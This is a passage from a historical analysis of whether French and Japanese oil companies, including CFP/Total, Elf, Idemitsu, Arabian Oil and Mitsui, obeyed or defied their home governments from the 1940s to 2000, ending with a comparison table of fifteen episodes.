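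Exxon and Mobil then joined Aramco without their French partner, although the Red Line Agreement forbade it. CFP threatened to sue, and French diplomats protested in London and Washington. In 1948 CFP gave up its claim to Saudi oil in return for higher output in Iraq and oil at cost. Nouschi compares this to swapping a fine new pair of trousers for an old button. Conlin thinks that France did better than French historians have allowed, given how weak it was. Nouschi's own account supports Conlin, since it describes a government that needed American dollars and grain and could hardly sustain a long fight with American companies. Iraqi crude was also the only oil that France could buy without spending scarce dollars or sterling.

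Sampson writes that French governments long regarded CFP as their chosen instrument, but by the end of the 1960s its executives were increasingly separate from the foreign ministry. By then CFP was a member of the Iranian consortium, and its Total subsidiary was selling fuel bound for Rhodesia while British diplomats complained to Paris.

### Guillaumat's company

Pierre Guillaumat, an engineer and the son of a general, wanted oil that France would not have to share with the majors. The journalist Pierre Péan told the deputies that Guillaumat never forgot how Standard Oil had cut off the French army in the First World War. Nouschi's account suggests that Guillaumat misremembered, since the American companies sent the army its petrol in 1917 and their threats to stop supplies came only in peacetime. But many others in France also concluded that the country needed its own oil.

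The state had formed a company in 1939 to exploit a gas find in the south-west. In October 1945 de Gaulle set up a bureau to look for oil in France and its empire, with Guillaumat in charge. Drillers found gas at Lacq in 1951 and oil in the Algerian Sahara in 1956. In 1966 the government merged its companies into one group, soon known by its brand name, Elf. Guillaumat, who had run the government's fuel directorate from 1944 to 1951 and later served as a minister under de Gaulle, headed Elf from 1965 to 1977.

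Loïk Le Floch-Prigent, who ran Elf from 1989 to 1993, said that Guillaumat had persuaded de Gaulle in 1962 to create "a parallel structure of real oil technicians" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2003). Guillaumat had worked for the French intelligence services during the war and kept the friends he made there. According to Péan, Guillaumat and his friends thought that Elf was France and that an attack on one was an attack on the other.

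Full ownership did not ensure that the government controlled Elf. The ministers who were supposed to supervise the company depended on the fuel directorate, which Guillaumat had staffed with his own men. In 1974 Julien Schvartz, the rapporteur of a parliamentary inquiry into the oil companies, asked whether the state was to be found in the directorate, in the office of the government's energy delegate or at the head of Elf. In July 1980 the minister of industry, André Giraud, complained about Elf's business in Libya, saying that the company had once again flouted the state's authority and that an oil and financial complex was threatening the Republic. Elf's new chairman, Albin Chalandon, himself a former minister, accused the prime minister and his colleagues of trying to weaken the company.

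### Algeria, Iraq and the oil shortage

When Algeria became independent in 1962, French companies kept their Saharan oilfields. In the dispute that led to nationalisation, the minister of industry, François-Xavier Ortoli, was ready to pay the Algerian government 675 million francs. Guillaumat fought the payment because President Houari Boumediene was planning to take over the French companies. In February 1971 Boumediene took 51 per cent of them. Guillaumat had taken a harder line with Algeria than the French government, which was trying to save a wider relationship with a former colony.

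After Algeria's seizure, CFP and Elf went to court to stop others from buying the oil. Any refiner that accepted a cargo risked a lawsuit. American officials judged, in papers collected in *Documents on Iran and Iraq, 1969–1972*, that this legal action had kept much of Algeria's nationalised oil off the market. They expected the Western companies to use the same tactic against Iraq if it nationalised their fields.

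On 1 June 1972, Iraq took over the northern fields of the Iraq Petroleum Company. Shortly before, Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, had flown secretly to Paris. According to Time's *The Price of Derring-Do*, nobody knew whether he had told the French about the takeover in advance. He returned in June to see President Georges Pompidou, and then announced that CFP would take 23 per cent of Iraq's oil for the next ten years, almost exactly its old share. CFP had agreed to buy oil that Iraq had taken from its partners, although it had sued the buyers of its own nationalised oil a year earlier.

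CFP had looked after France first, but its separate deal with Iraq also gave Iraq a way to compensate CFP's partners, so they had less reason to complain. In the settlement that American officials described in 1973, Iraq offered the companies oil worth about $300 million and repayment of $70 million in loans. The companies owed Iraq more than $360 million in back taxes, so the sums nearly cancelled out, but they were also to receive low-cost oil through CFP's contract.

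Claude Angeli, the editor of the newspaper Le Canard enchaîné, told the deputies that the company had inspired France's early policy towards Iraq. It had kept an office there, supplied information, and encouraged the government to replace the British and Americans. But he insisted that politicians, not the company, had made the decisions. Saddam's meeting with Pompidou fits this account, since Saddam could not have expected to need a president for a purely commercial deal. He wanted a friend in the West, and Pompidou wanted oil that did not depend on the majors.

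During the embargo of 1973, the Arab producers classed France as friendly, and French ministers, like Heath, demanded full supplies. They had more leverage than he did, because Exxon, Shell and BP all needed French licences to sell in France, but revoking a licence would have removed a supplier during a shortage. Ministers also lacked reliable information. The Schvartz inquiry found the companies very polite but their information incomplete or misleading, and compared investigating them to wandering through a maze. After the crisis, the government tried to secure supplies through direct deals with producing states. *Oil for Atoms* (2022) describes how the Shah offered France oil in exchange for nuclear technology, and how Iraq used the rivalry among Gulf states to get a French reactor as well.

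### Elf in Gabon, Nigeria and Chad

For many years, the two French companies followed an unwritten rule that CFP worked in North Africa and the Middle East, and Elf in the rest of Africa. Gabon, a former French colony with few people and a lot of oil, mattered most to Elf. It sometimes provided 75 per cent of the company's profits, according to Global Policy Forum, and France used it as a base for soldiers and spies.

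Some people worked for both Elf and the French state. Maurice Robert, who came from the Africa section of France's foreign intelligence service, took a job with Elf while advising Gabon's president, Omar Bongo, on security. In 1979 he became the French ambassador to Gabon. The journalist Stephen Smith told French deputies that diplomats could leave the foreign ministry to run Elf's international affairs and return with a promotion. When a man with such a career asked Bongo for something, Bongo could hardly have known, and may not have cared, whether the man was acting for Elf or the French state.

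The Biafran war of 1967 to 1970 shows how hard it is to tell whether Elf was following the French state's orders or just shared its aims. De Gaulle favoured Biafra's secession from Nigeria and let arms reach the secessionists through Gabon. Elf had oil licences in eastern Nigeria, so it stood to gain from a grateful Biafran government. But de Gaulle also had a political motive, because a smaller Nigeria would have been less of a threat to French influence in West Africa. The political scientist Jean-François Bayart told the deputies that the foreign ministry had never been able to use Elf as an instrument in Nigeria.

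In the early 1990s Chevron left a group led by Exxon that planned to pump Chadian oil and pipe it through Cameroon to the sea, and Elf took a 20 per cent share. Bayart said that Elf had not wanted to join and did not believe the field was rich, but that Chad's president, Idriss Déby, had persuaded the French president's office to make it do so. Philippe Jaffré, who succeeded Le Floch-Prigent as Elf's chairman in 1993, denied that anyone had forced the company. Le Floch-Prigent had already told a magazine that Elf joined because it was his job to look after the French presence in Chad and Cameroon, and that he was also supposed to discreetly persuade the Americans to run the pipeline through the French-speaking part of Cameroon.

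Le Floch-Prigent is the better witness to the original motive because he had the job at the time, though when he gave his account he was also trying to justify his conduct at Elf. If Bayart is right, Elf was instructed to do this and obeyed against its commercial judgement. Aubert and colleagues asked the foreign ministry for the diplomatic telegrams about Chad, Congo and Burma, but the ministry never sent them, even after a reminder.

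Elf could also get French diplomats to act on its behalf. In 1996 the Angolan government was obstructing French firms because it thought France was too close to the UNITA rebels. Elf asked the foreign ministry for help, the ministry made more effort with Angola, and Elf got an exploration area it had wanted.

### Congo-Brazzaville

Pascal Lissouba won Congo's presidential election in 1992 and found that the state could not pay its civil servants. Elf refused him an advance, so he borrowed $150 million from Occidental against future oil. He then raised the state's share of oil revenue from 17 to 33 per cent by making Elf compete with American companies. In June 1997 a civil war broke out between his forces and those of his predecessor, Denis Sassou Nguesso. Angolan troops joined Sassou in October, and he took power.

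Lissouba sued Elf in Paris, alleging that it had helped to overthrow him because he had made it pay more. He pointed out that Elf had kept its staff in the oil port of Pointe-Noire while the Italian state company ENI withdrew its people, which suggested to him that Elf knew it was safe. This is weak evidence, since Elf had more to lose there than ENI did. Lissouba also admitted that he had used some of Elf's payments to buy heavy weapons. In the hearings that the Assemblée nationale published, the journalist Airy Routier put the sum at 100 million francs, paid through a bank that Elf owned jointly with the governments of Gabon and Congo. Elf denied that the transaction took place.

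During the war, Sassou's supporters had pressed Elf to stop paying royalties to Lissouba, much as the State Department had pressed Gulf in Angola. Angeli said that the French president's office had stopped supporting Lissouba, which left Elf in an awkward position. A foreign ministry official replied that each side had accused Elf of helping the other, and that Elf's business had never determined French diplomacy. All these claims could be true if Elf paid whoever governed the country and tried to stay on good terms with whoever might govern it next. By 1997 the state had sold its shares in Elf and lost its simplest means of control. It had kept a special right to veto the sale of a few assets, including Elf Gabon and Elf Congo.

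### The trial of 2003

Oil companies often paid commissions to host governments or middlemen to win contracts. French companies could deduct these commissions from their taxable profits if they could justify them. Valérie Lecasble, a business journalist, told the deputies that Elf regularly took back 5 to 10 per cent of its commissions for French parties and politicians, which was illegal. Routier said that Elf's commissions rose from 300 million francs a year to 800 million under Le Floch-Prigent, partly because he was trying to take Elf into new countries. If Lecasble's percentages applied to all of these commissions, the amount taken back rose from 15–30 million francs a year to 40–80 million.

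In November 2003 a Paris court sentenced Le Floch-Prigent and his associate Alfred Sirven to five years in prison, and André Tarallo, who ran the company's African business, to four. Estimates of the money taken between 1989 and 1993 range from €300 million to €350 million. According to the Taipei Times (2003), the judge told Le Floch-Prigent that he bore "the primary responsibility" and was personally behind most of the thefts.

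Tarallo testified that Elf paid about £10 million a year in cash to Gabon's president and large sums to leaders in Angola, Cameroon and Congo. The Mail & Guardian reported that the payments were partly meant to keep these leaders loyal to France. In DW's view, the trial had exposed a system that French governments could use. But The Independent reported that investigators had failed to substantiate the claim that Elf was a secret agency of the French state.

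That failure is weaker evidence than it looks. As Global Witness' *Elf verdict jails guilty their bitter legacy remains* points out, the court convicted the three men of skimming money from Elf's slush funds to spend on themselves, not of bribing African leaders. It did not have to decide who had wanted the leaders bribed. The defendants also had a strong incentive to say that they had served France. Evidence from outside the courtroom, such as Robert's career and the decree about Gabon and Congo, is therefore stronger evidence of a close link with the state.

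The managers' private spending, however, served no policy. Officials did not always direct the payments that had a political purpose, either, and in one case Elf paid people in government to help it. DW reports that Le Floch-Prigent testified to approving money for politicians, and secret payments to French and German intelligence agents, to keep Elf's purchase of the Leuna refinery in eastern Germany from collapsing.

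In Gabon, Elf and the French state wanted much the same thing for thirty years and often sent the same men to get it. Elf can reasonably be called an instrument of the state there, though few orders have come to light. The secrecy this arrangement required also let Elf's managers pursue their own business and steal, because no ministry checked payments it did not want to know about. Routier said that Elf destroyed the papers once it confirmed that the money had arrived.

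Jaffré told the deputies that Elf's history was ordinary and no different from BP's or ENI's. He also warned them that press rumours led Africans to attack Elf's staff, and asked them to consider the effects their written conclusions might have. The deputies were shocked.

### Conoco and Total in Iran

In March 1995 the American company Conoco signed a contract worth about $1 billion to develop two Iranian offshore fields. It was the first such deal for an American oil company since the 1979 revolution. Within days President Clinton announced an order forbidding Americans to finance or manage oil development in Iran. Conoco had too much business in the United States to resist, and it gave up the contract. In July Total took over the fields.

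The US Congress then passed a law in 1996, sponsored by Senator Alfonse D'Amato, that threatened sanctions in the United States against any company, including foreign ones, that invested heavily in Iranian or Libyan oil. In September 1997 Total signed another contract, for Iran's huge South Pars gas field. Dominique Perreau of the French foreign ministry told the deputies that the government had let the project go ahead and didn't need to approve the contract because it was lawful.

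This made the government sound more passive than it was. The state had sold its shares in Total by then, but its agreements with the company ran until March 2000 and still allowed the government's representative to suspend decisions that affected foreign policy. French officials also held companies back when they wanted to. Total and Elf had been negotiating since 1992 for two large fields in Iraq, then under United Nations sanctions, and had almost finished. Perreau said the government was dissuading them from going further, although both companies feared losing the fields to British and American rivals once the sanctions ended.

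When the government approved of a project, it could take on some of the risk. In 1994 a state-backed insurer insured Total's gas investment in Burma for 2.4 billion francs against political risk, although the country's military rulers were using forced labour. For South Pars, Total mainly needed diplomatic support against the American sanctions, and the French government provided it. The three deputies had doubts about Total's growing presence in Iran, but they too called the American law unacceptable, because it applied to companies outside the United States.

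The American oil companies did not criticise Total's contract. The deputies thought the companies hoped it would lead Congress to relax the law, and Lecasble suspected that Total had cleared the contract with them beforehand. In May 1998 the Clinton administration waived the sanctions against Total and its partners, but American companies still could not invest in Iran.

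## Japan's oil companies and trading houses, 1953 to 2000

Japan had even less oil than France, and it never built one large company to find oil abroad. Instead, private refiners, one private producer and the trading houses (general merchants such as Mitsui and Marubeni) bought or pumped oil overseas. The government lent them money and told them, usually informally, what it wanted them to do. In the winter of 1979, a dozen of these firms bought Iranian oil that the United States had refused, even after the trade ministry had asked them to stop.

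### The Nissho Maru

Idemitsu Kosan began importing petrol from California after the American occupation of Japan ended in 1952. According to Asia Times, the American majors then cut off its supplies to keep control of the Japanese market. The company's founder, Sazo Idemitsu, turned to Iran, which was selling its oil cheaply because of the British boycott. He paid 30 per cent less than the market price, according to Azimi's *Japan's Iran Moment*. His tanker, the Nissho Maru, sailed for Abadan in March 1953 and left the port in April with 18,000 tons of oil.

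The Japanese government had regained its sovereignty only a year earlier and had good reason not to offend Britain, but the ship's arrival in Iran had made the front pages in Japan, and the country needed cheap fuel. International News Service's *Idemitsu Kosan and Iran* (1953) reported that Britain had made inquiries and that the Japanese government seemed unable to promise to intervene. The newspaper Yomiuri expected British and American companies to dump their own stocks on the Japanese market unless the government kept the Iranian oil out.

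On 8 May Anglo-Iranian asked the Tokyo District Court to forbid the unloading (The Press, *Oil Sold to Japan*, 1953). Its case depended on who owned the cargo. If Iran had no right to take the company's property without compensation, it could not sell the oil to Idemitsu, and the 18,000 tons still belonged to Anglo-Iranian. This raised the question of whether a Japanese court should recognise a foreign government's act that might be contrary to international law (*Anglo-Iranian Oil Company v Idemitsu Kosan Kabushiki Kaisha*, 1953).

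On 27 May the District Court rejected the application, so Idemitsu was free to sell its oil (Papers Past's *Persian Oil for Japan*). The ruling spared Japanese ministers from choosing between Britain and a popular businessman. His government had neither sent him to Iran nor stopped him.

### The Arabian Oil Company

Four years later another Japanese businessman, Taro Yamashita, went looking for an oil concession. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait shared a stretch of desert on the Gulf coast. American companies already held the rights on land, but the two governments wanted someone else for the waters offshore. According to MEED's *Saudi Arabia the target as Japan refines its Middle East strategy*, Saudi Arabia awarded its half to Yamashita's trading company at the end of 1957. Two months later the rights passed to the new Arabian Oil Company, which obtained the Kuwaiti half in July 1958.

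Yamashita won the concessions by offering better terms than the majors. The National's *Old partner Japan back as sun rises on new day for oil* says that for the first time Gulf producers would receive a majority. This must mean a majority of the profits, because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait at first held only 10 per cent each of the company's shares. The majors had reason to worry about even a small company paying more than half, since every other host state could ask them for the same. Yamashita had no older concessions, so his generous offer raised his costs only on the new ones.

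He was well connected in politics, but the government did not send him. The journalist Carla Chahrour writes that the government announced its support for the company after he signed the Saudi agreement. The company's first trial production succeeded in January 1960, according to *Japan-Saudi Arabia Relations*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By 1973 the company supplied about 5 per cent of Japan's crude oil. The next year the two host states raised their combined stake from 20 to 60 per cent.

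The Arabian Oil Company was vulnerable because it relied on a single field and could not threaten, as Exxon could, to pump more in another country. When its Saudi concession was about to expire in February 2000, Saudi Arabia asked a price for renewal that neither the company nor the Japanese government would meet. The company's president held final talks in Riyadh, and the Japanese trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, announced that they had failed less than a day before the concession expired (Petroleum News' *Japanese oil company fails to renew Saudi concession* (2000)).

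Arabian Oil, Japan's most successful oil producer, still had its Kuwaiti rights, but Kuwait's parliament wanted the country to develop its own oil. Al Bawaba's *Arabian Oil, Kuwait Finalizing Deals on Khafji Field* reports that the company offered to separate its right to buy crude from the rest of the contract, so that it would not appear to own the field. Kuwait wanted a shorter purchase deal than the roughly ten years the company sought.

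### The state oil corporation

In 1967 the government founded the Japan Petroleum Development Corporation, later renamed the Japan National Oil Corporation, to help private firms look for oil. It invested in exploration companies and lent them money that they had to repay only if they found oil. If a company spent 10 billion yen on exploration, half of it borrowed from the corporation, and found no oil, the company and the public would each lose 5 billion yen. The corporation did not at first run oilfields itself.

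The government could also take part ownership of a large venture, through the corporation or its overseas aid fund. Officials then called the venture a "national project" (Baker Institute, 2020). The first was the Japan Oil Development Company, which dates from 1973. The label signaled to foreign governments that Japan as a country had a stake in the venture, even if private companies had started and still managed it.

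Japanese oil exploration had poor results. Russell (1976), in *Japan and the Middle East Since the 1973 Oil Crisis*, a study for a State Department seminar, counted only seven oil strikes by Japanese firms since 1973. Other countries' companies already held most of the promising areas. Japan had some sixty small exploration companies, and efforts to merge them into one efficient firm had made little progress, perhaps partly because cheap public money let them carry on without finding much oil. Russell also noted that Japan had no vertically integrated oil company, one that produced crude, refined it and sold the products.

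France had two such companies by then. Hughes's *Globalizing Oil* compares Japan and France with the United States. He finds that after the oil crises of the 1970s, governments across the advanced industrial countries freed prices, lowered barriers to trade and privatised state oil companies, although the crises might have been expected to make them tighten control. Hughes argues that the crises changed companies' risks and opportunities, and that some companies were better able to benefit than others. This helps to explain why some governments kept supporting domestic firms while opening their markets.

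His argument fits the contrast between France and Japan. Total and Elf grew up under state protection but had their own crude oil and refineries, so by the 1990s they could compete abroad without the state as a shareholder. A Japanese exploration company with no oil or filling stations had much less to gain from an open market and more need of a public lender. The difference also mattered in a crisis, when a French minister could summon the heads of two companies but his Japanese counterpart had to influence dozens of refiners, explorers and trading houses that competed for the same cargoes.

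### The turn towards the Arabs in 1973

When the Arab producers cut their output in October 1973, they were supplying about 45 per cent of Japan's oil. But American-based companies delivered some three-quarters of the oil Japan bought from OPEC countries. Japan therefore risked its supplies if it offended the Arab producers, and perhaps also if it offended the Americans.

*Navigating a Sea of Interests* (Abou Khalil, 2023), a study of Japanese policy in this crisis and the next, describes a disagreement between two ministries. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which was responsible for keeping factories supplied, wanted to support the Arab position. Shinsaku Hogen, the most senior official at the foreign ministry, warned that if Japan took the Arabs' side, the majors might cut off its oil and the United States might buy fewer Japanese goods.

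On 26 October the foreign ministry gave the Saudi ambassador a note opposing Israel's annexation of occupied land and supporting the Palestinians' legitimate rights. The Arab governments found it too vague. Business leaders began to press for more, and on 14 November the president of Keidanren, the federation of big business, urged the prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, to adopt policies in line with the Arab requests. The next day Henry Kissinger asked Tanaka not to give in. Tanaka asked whether the United States would make up any oil Japan lost, and Kissinger refused.

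Sohei Mizuno, the president of the Arabian Oil Company, saw Tanaka a few days later to tell him how serious the situation was. Mizuno had first gone to Keidanren's honorary president, who advised him to see the prime minister. Saudi Arabia had already told Mizuno's company to cut production by 10 per cent by the start of December and to expect further cuts.

On 22 November 1973 the Japanese government called on Israel to withdraw from all the occupied territories, endorsed the Palestinians' right to self-determination and warned that it might reconsider its relations with Israel. Arab governments then exempted Japan from a further 5 per cent cut in oil supplies planned for December, though the earlier cuts remained. In December the deputy prime minister, Takeo Miki, toured the Middle East offering aid, including 38 billion yen in credit to Egypt for the Suez Canal. On 25 December the Arab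 producers classed Japan as a friendly country.

It is hard to say how much the businessmen contributed to the change in policy. Mizuno carried a host state's pressure to his own government, much as Aramco's executives had done in Washington, and in Tokyo the government changed its policy. But the trade ministry had wanted the change before he called, and business was divided. Keidanren's vice-chairman belonged to a group that opposed risking the American alliance. Abou Khalil gives more weight to Kissinger's refusal, and the timing supports her, since Tanaka had asked the Americans for an alternative and learned that they had none.

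The government also cited the independence of private firms to deflect diplomatic pressure. Most large Japanese companies observed the Arab boycott of Israel, and the United States wanted this to stop. Officials answered that Japan was a free country and that companies chose their own trading partners. Abou Khalil points out that the government strongly assisted big companies doing business with the Arab states when it thought Japan's interests required it.

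### The oil that America refused

In November 1979 Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran, and on 12 November President Carter banned US imports of Iranian crude. He told Margaret Thatcher in a letter (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1979) that the ban would take oil out of the dispute and show that Americans were willing to make sacrifices. He also wrote to Masayoshi Ohira, the Japanese prime minister, saying he wanted him "particularly to have an explanation of this latest step".

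Iran stopped selling to American companies, so the oil they would have delivered to Japan and other countries also needed new buyers. The U.S. State Department predicted in its *Telegram From the Department of State to Selected Diplomatic Posts* that countries that used to get Iranian oil through American firms would try to buy it directly, and might increase their purchases somewhat.

In late 1979, Iran provided about 11 per cent of Japan's oil. American companies had been delivering less to Japan since the Iranian revolution earlier that year, partly because they filled American orders first. Time's *Good Will Toward Men?* puts their shipments to Japan at 1.4 million barrels a day in 1978 and about 1 million in late 1979. Ohira later described a much steeper fall, from 1.9 million barrels to 400,000, and expected the rest to disappear.

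Iran now asked the Japanese to pay a high price for the oil that the Americans had refused. On 15 November the ministries disagreed again. The foreign ministry wanted to consult the Americans and Europeans before Japan bought any extra. The trade ministry did not object to buying on the spot market, where traders sell single cargoes at the price of the day, as long as the price was not too high.

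At a summit in Tokyo in June 1979, the United States, Japan and five other importing countries promised to try to moderate buying on the spot market, because companies competing for cargoes were driving up the price. Even the US commitment was weak. The US government's audit office found that the country had no programme to influence its own oil companies' spot purchases directly (GAO 1980).

The trading houses and refiners bought about 20 million barrels according to Abou Khalil, or 21 million according to Time. They paid up to $45 a barrel, about twice the average OPEC price. If every barrel had cost $45, 21 million barrels would have cost about $945 million, about half of it a premium over the OPEC average. The purchases equalled about five weeks of Japan's usual imports from Iran. When Iran said it would no longer accept dollars, the buyers paid in German marks.

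The companies feared that Iran would stop exporting to America's allies if they did not buy its oil. Japanese officials said that Iran had threatened to suspend talks on how much oil Japan could buy in 1980. Sceptical American officials noted that Japan had enough oil in storage for a hundred days. Both may have been right, since the companies could get through the winter without these cargoes but may have had to buy them to keep their access to Iranian oil the following year.

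### Vance's rebuke

On 10 December the US Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, met the Japanese foreign minister, Saburo Okita, in Paris and told him that the world had to act as one. An American official accused the trading companies of buying with "unseemly haste", and Japanese banks of helping Iran get round the American freeze on its assets. The same official rated Japan's concern about the hostages at one on a scale of one to fourteen.

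Officials in Tokyo replied that the Americans did not understand how completely Japan depended on imported oil, according to a digest of the next day's news, *Tuesday December 11, 1979* (1979). Okita considered the public criticism a humiliation for his country. But when Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, complained to the Japanese ambassador about a weak statement at the United Nations and the banks' conduct, the ambassador agreed that his country was "very selfish" (U.S. State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*).

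The United States could hurt Japan far more than it could hurt Iran. It was buying $26 billion of Japanese goods a year, and members of Congress proposed a 50 per cent tariff on goods from countries that did not cooperate over Iran. On 14 December, four days after the Paris meeting, Ohira's cabinet decided to cut oil imports from Iran to their pre-crisis level and to stop Japanese banks from extending new credit to it.

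Naohiro Amaya, a senior trade ministry official, went to Washington and apologised. He told the US Secretary of Energy that imports from Iran would fall from 800,000 barrels a day to about 600,000. The government had also asked the companies to resell all the oil they had bought for more than $39 a barrel.

The quarrel over the banks was harder to settle. On 17 December Robert Carswell of the US Treasury repeated the accusations to Takehiro Sagami, a vice-minister of finance. Sagami asked for specific proof, which Carswell refused to give. Sagami believed that German and Swiss banks were doing the same, and concluded that the Americans were making an example of Japan to pressure Western Europe.

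Some Iranian oil reached the United States as well. In March 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan finds trail of Iranian oil leads to American ports* reported that ships were still unloading it there in January, two months after Carter's ban. The Americans explained that the voyage took forty to fifty days and that strikes had delayed the ships. Japan's foreign ministry seemed to accept this explanation, but the trade ministry was still checking it. One official source said Japan might not protest because of its own guilt. The Japanese had reportedly spread out deliveries of their Iranian oil to avoid criticism.

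### How far the firms obeyed

The trade ministry dealt with companies mainly through what the Japanese called administrative guidance. An official would ask a company to do something that no law required, and the company usually had reason to agree because it would need the ministry's help later. The ministry had protected whole industries from imports and helped them obtain foreign currency and technology. Guidance was quick and could be tactful, but it left few formal orders, so it could be hard to show afterwards exactly what a company had agreed to do.

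At first, in November 1979, the ministry asked importers not to pay unreasonably high prices for Iranian oil, but set no limit on how much they could buy. After its officials talked to the foreign ministry and the Japanese ambassador in Washington, the minister asked the companies to stop buying on the spot market altogether. Abou Khalil reports that twelve companies disregarded him and bought more than half of the oil originally meant for America.

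Japanese officials gave two explanations. One was that companies and junior officials in the ministry had overlooked the minister's order. The other was that the oil was already on its way to Japan when the government decided against buying it. The second is plausible for many of the cargoes, given how long the voyage took, and would mean the companies had bought the oil while the ministry still allowed it. If the first is right, junior officials may have let the companies think the minister did not mean the order.

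Neither explanation accounts well for the prices. The ministry had asked for restraint on price from the beginning, and the companies paid about twice what OPEC oil cost on average. They had received the request and understood its purpose, so the prices are better evidence of defiance than the disputed order to stop buying, although the companies could have argued that "unreasonably high" was a matter of opinion, at least until the ministry named $39 in December. But for most of November the government had no settled policy. The two ministries disagreed, and a trading house that bought Iranian oil was doing roughly what one of them had said it could do.

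Late in December, Iran cut its asking price to about $30 a barrel and offered thirteen Japanese firms 460,000 barrels a day (The Press' *Iran drops asking price for oil in Japanese deal* (1979)). The firms may have earned this contract by buying in November, but they might have got it anyway, because Iran had lost its American customers and needed Japan too.

In April 1980 Iran asked for another $2.50 a barrel, bringing the price to $35. This time the ministry told importers to refuse, citing weak demand in Japan and the risk of foreign criticism, and they did (Papers Past's *Tokyo in crisis search for oil after Iran blow*). Papers Past's *Iran set to cut off Japan oil* quotes companies saying they would not budge, although Iran threatened to stop their supplies of 520,000 barrels a day. Iran carried out the threat and, according to Shehadi (1981) in *Economic Sanctions and Iranian Trade*,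 also cut off BP and Shell, which had refused the increase too.

The same kind of informal request failed in November but worked in April, when the ministry gave importers an exact price to refuse. The market had also changed. In November the companies feared running short. By April they had trouble selling the oil they had and could see that BP and Shell were also refusing, so they might well have turned down $35 without any guidance. On 24 April Japan joined the European Community in imposing diplomatic and economic sanctions on Iran (Past Daily's *April 24, 1980* (2026)).

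### Mitsui's plant

Throughout these months Japan had a large, unfinished petrochemical complex in Iran. The trading house Mitsui and several chemical companies had agreed early in the 1970s to build it with Iran's state petrochemical company. It was Japan's largest private investment abroad, requiring nearly $2 billion in Japanese capital, and more than a hundred companies and twenty banks had an indirect share in it. The Japanese government had helped from early on. According to the Baker Institute's figures, it provided an aid loan of 28.8 billion yen in 1976 and a further 60 billion yen through its export-import bank.

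The revolution stopped construction in the spring of 1979. Mitsui's partners worried about delay and rising costs, and in August Keidanren asked the government to make the plant a national project. Amaya, who apologised in Washington that December, went to Tehran in September and returned with assurances that Iran would not nationalise the plant and would supply it with natural gas.

On 12 October the cabinet agreed to invest 20 billion yen and lend another 80 billion. Amaya and his colleagues thought this would secure good relations with Iran, Japan's second-largest oil supplier. The trade minister then asked Iran for 30 per cent more oil. Three weeks later the hostage crisis began. The public money now committed to Iran gave the trade ministry its own reason to avoid a quarrel with Tehran when the question of the American oil came up.

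Business had proposed the arrangement, and the state had taken on part of a private risk because it wanted the oil that the deal might bring. After that, neither could easily leave. Iran stopped supplying the plant in May 1980 and threatened to have Hungary finish it. That autumn Iraq invaded Iran, and the Iraqi air force repeatedly bombed the site while Japanese engineers were still there.

In October 1980 Mitsui's president, Toshikuni Yahiro, said that private companies had reached the limit of the risk they could bear and needed more help from the government. Interest on the loans was costing about 100 million yen a day, which over 200 days would equal the state's 20 billion yen of capital. The trade minister, Rokusuke Tanaka, called Yahiro's statement "self-interested" and said that Mitsui could not decide alone for more than a hundred companies. A year earlier, critics had accused his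 ministry of favouring Mitsui.

Mitsui had a reason not to walk out, because the government's export insurance might not cover all its losses unless Iran ended the contract. Officials wanted to wait until the war was over and someone could inspect the damage. Mitsui asked the export-import bank for new loans, but the Japanese lenders wanted Iran to accept a delay in repayment, and Iran refused. Mitsui then asked Iran for 9 billion yen, which Iran also refused. The Japanese partners considered paying part of the bill themselves but eventually stopped all payments to the project. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Japan and the US Converging on Iran* dates their withdrawal to 1984.

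## What separated obedience from defiance

Most home governments could withhold something from their oil companies, as Japan could with Mitsui's export insurance. Host states could usually take the companies' oilfields. The table compares fifteen episodes by what each side could take away, how clearly the home government asked, and what the company did.

| Episode | State shareholding | What the home government asked | What the home state could withhold | What the host state could seize or stop | Home government united? | What the company did |
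|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bid for the Saudi concession, 1943 | None | An offer to buy shares | Aid to the king, steel, refinery finance | The whole concession | No | Did not sell |
| Anglo-Iranian's terms for Iran, 1948–50 | About 51% | Nothing specific, except to hold down the dividend | Diplomatic support, steel | Most of its business | No | Set its own terms, froze the dividend |
| American majors and the Iranian consortium, 1953–54 | None | To join, on stated terms | Protection from prosecution | Little in Iran, much elsewhere | Yes, once Justice gave way | Joined |
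| Shell, BP and Rhodesia, 1965–78 | BP about half, Shell none | A criminal ban, then a formal notice in 1978 | Immunity from prosecution | South African subsidiaries | On the ban, but not on enforcing it | Supplied Rhodesia directly or indirectly until 1978 |
| The Tehran talks, 1971 | BP about 48%, American majors none | No order, but an envoy favoured separate talks | Antitrust clearance, diplomatic support | Gulf oilfields | No | Accepted separate talks |
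| Elf in Algeria, 1971 | State-owned | To accept a payment to Algeria | The chairman's job | Saharan oilfields | Doubtful | Fought the payment |
| CFP in Iraq, 1972 | 35% | No known order, but the president backed a deal | Import licences | Already nationalised | Apparently | Bought the oil |
| Aramco and the embargo, 1973–74 | None | Nothing specific (the order came from Saudi Arabia) | Tax credit, antitrust clearance | All its oilfields | No agreed plan | Enforced the embargo |
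| BP and Shell at Chequers, 1973 | BP 48%, Shell none | A spoken demand, not put in writing | North Sea licences | Property abroad | No | Refused, but BP secretly diverted some oil |
| Gulf in Angola, 1975–76 | None | To stop paying taxes | Diplomatic help | The Cabinda wells | The administration was, Congress was not | Put the taxes in escrow |
| Japanese buyers, November 1979 | None | Restraint on price, then to stop buying | Future favours | Future supplies | No | Mostly carried on buying |
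| Japanese buyers, April 1980 | None | To refuse a named price | Future favours | Current supplies | Yes | Refused it |
| Chevron in Angola, 1986 | None | A public hope | Permission to operate there | The Cabinda wells | No | Stayed |
| Elf in Chad, early 1990s | State-owned | To join a project, by some accounts | The chairman's job | Little so far | Unclear | Joined |
| Conoco in Iran, 1995 | None | A presidential ban | Its American business | Little so far | Yes | Gave up the contract |

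Some of these entries are matters of judgement. The row on Rhodesia covers thirteen years, and Elf's reasons for joining the Chad project are disputed. But in five rows the company fairly clearly did what the government wanted: the consortium, Gulf, the Japanese buyers in April 1980, Elf in Chad and Conoco.

### Ownership

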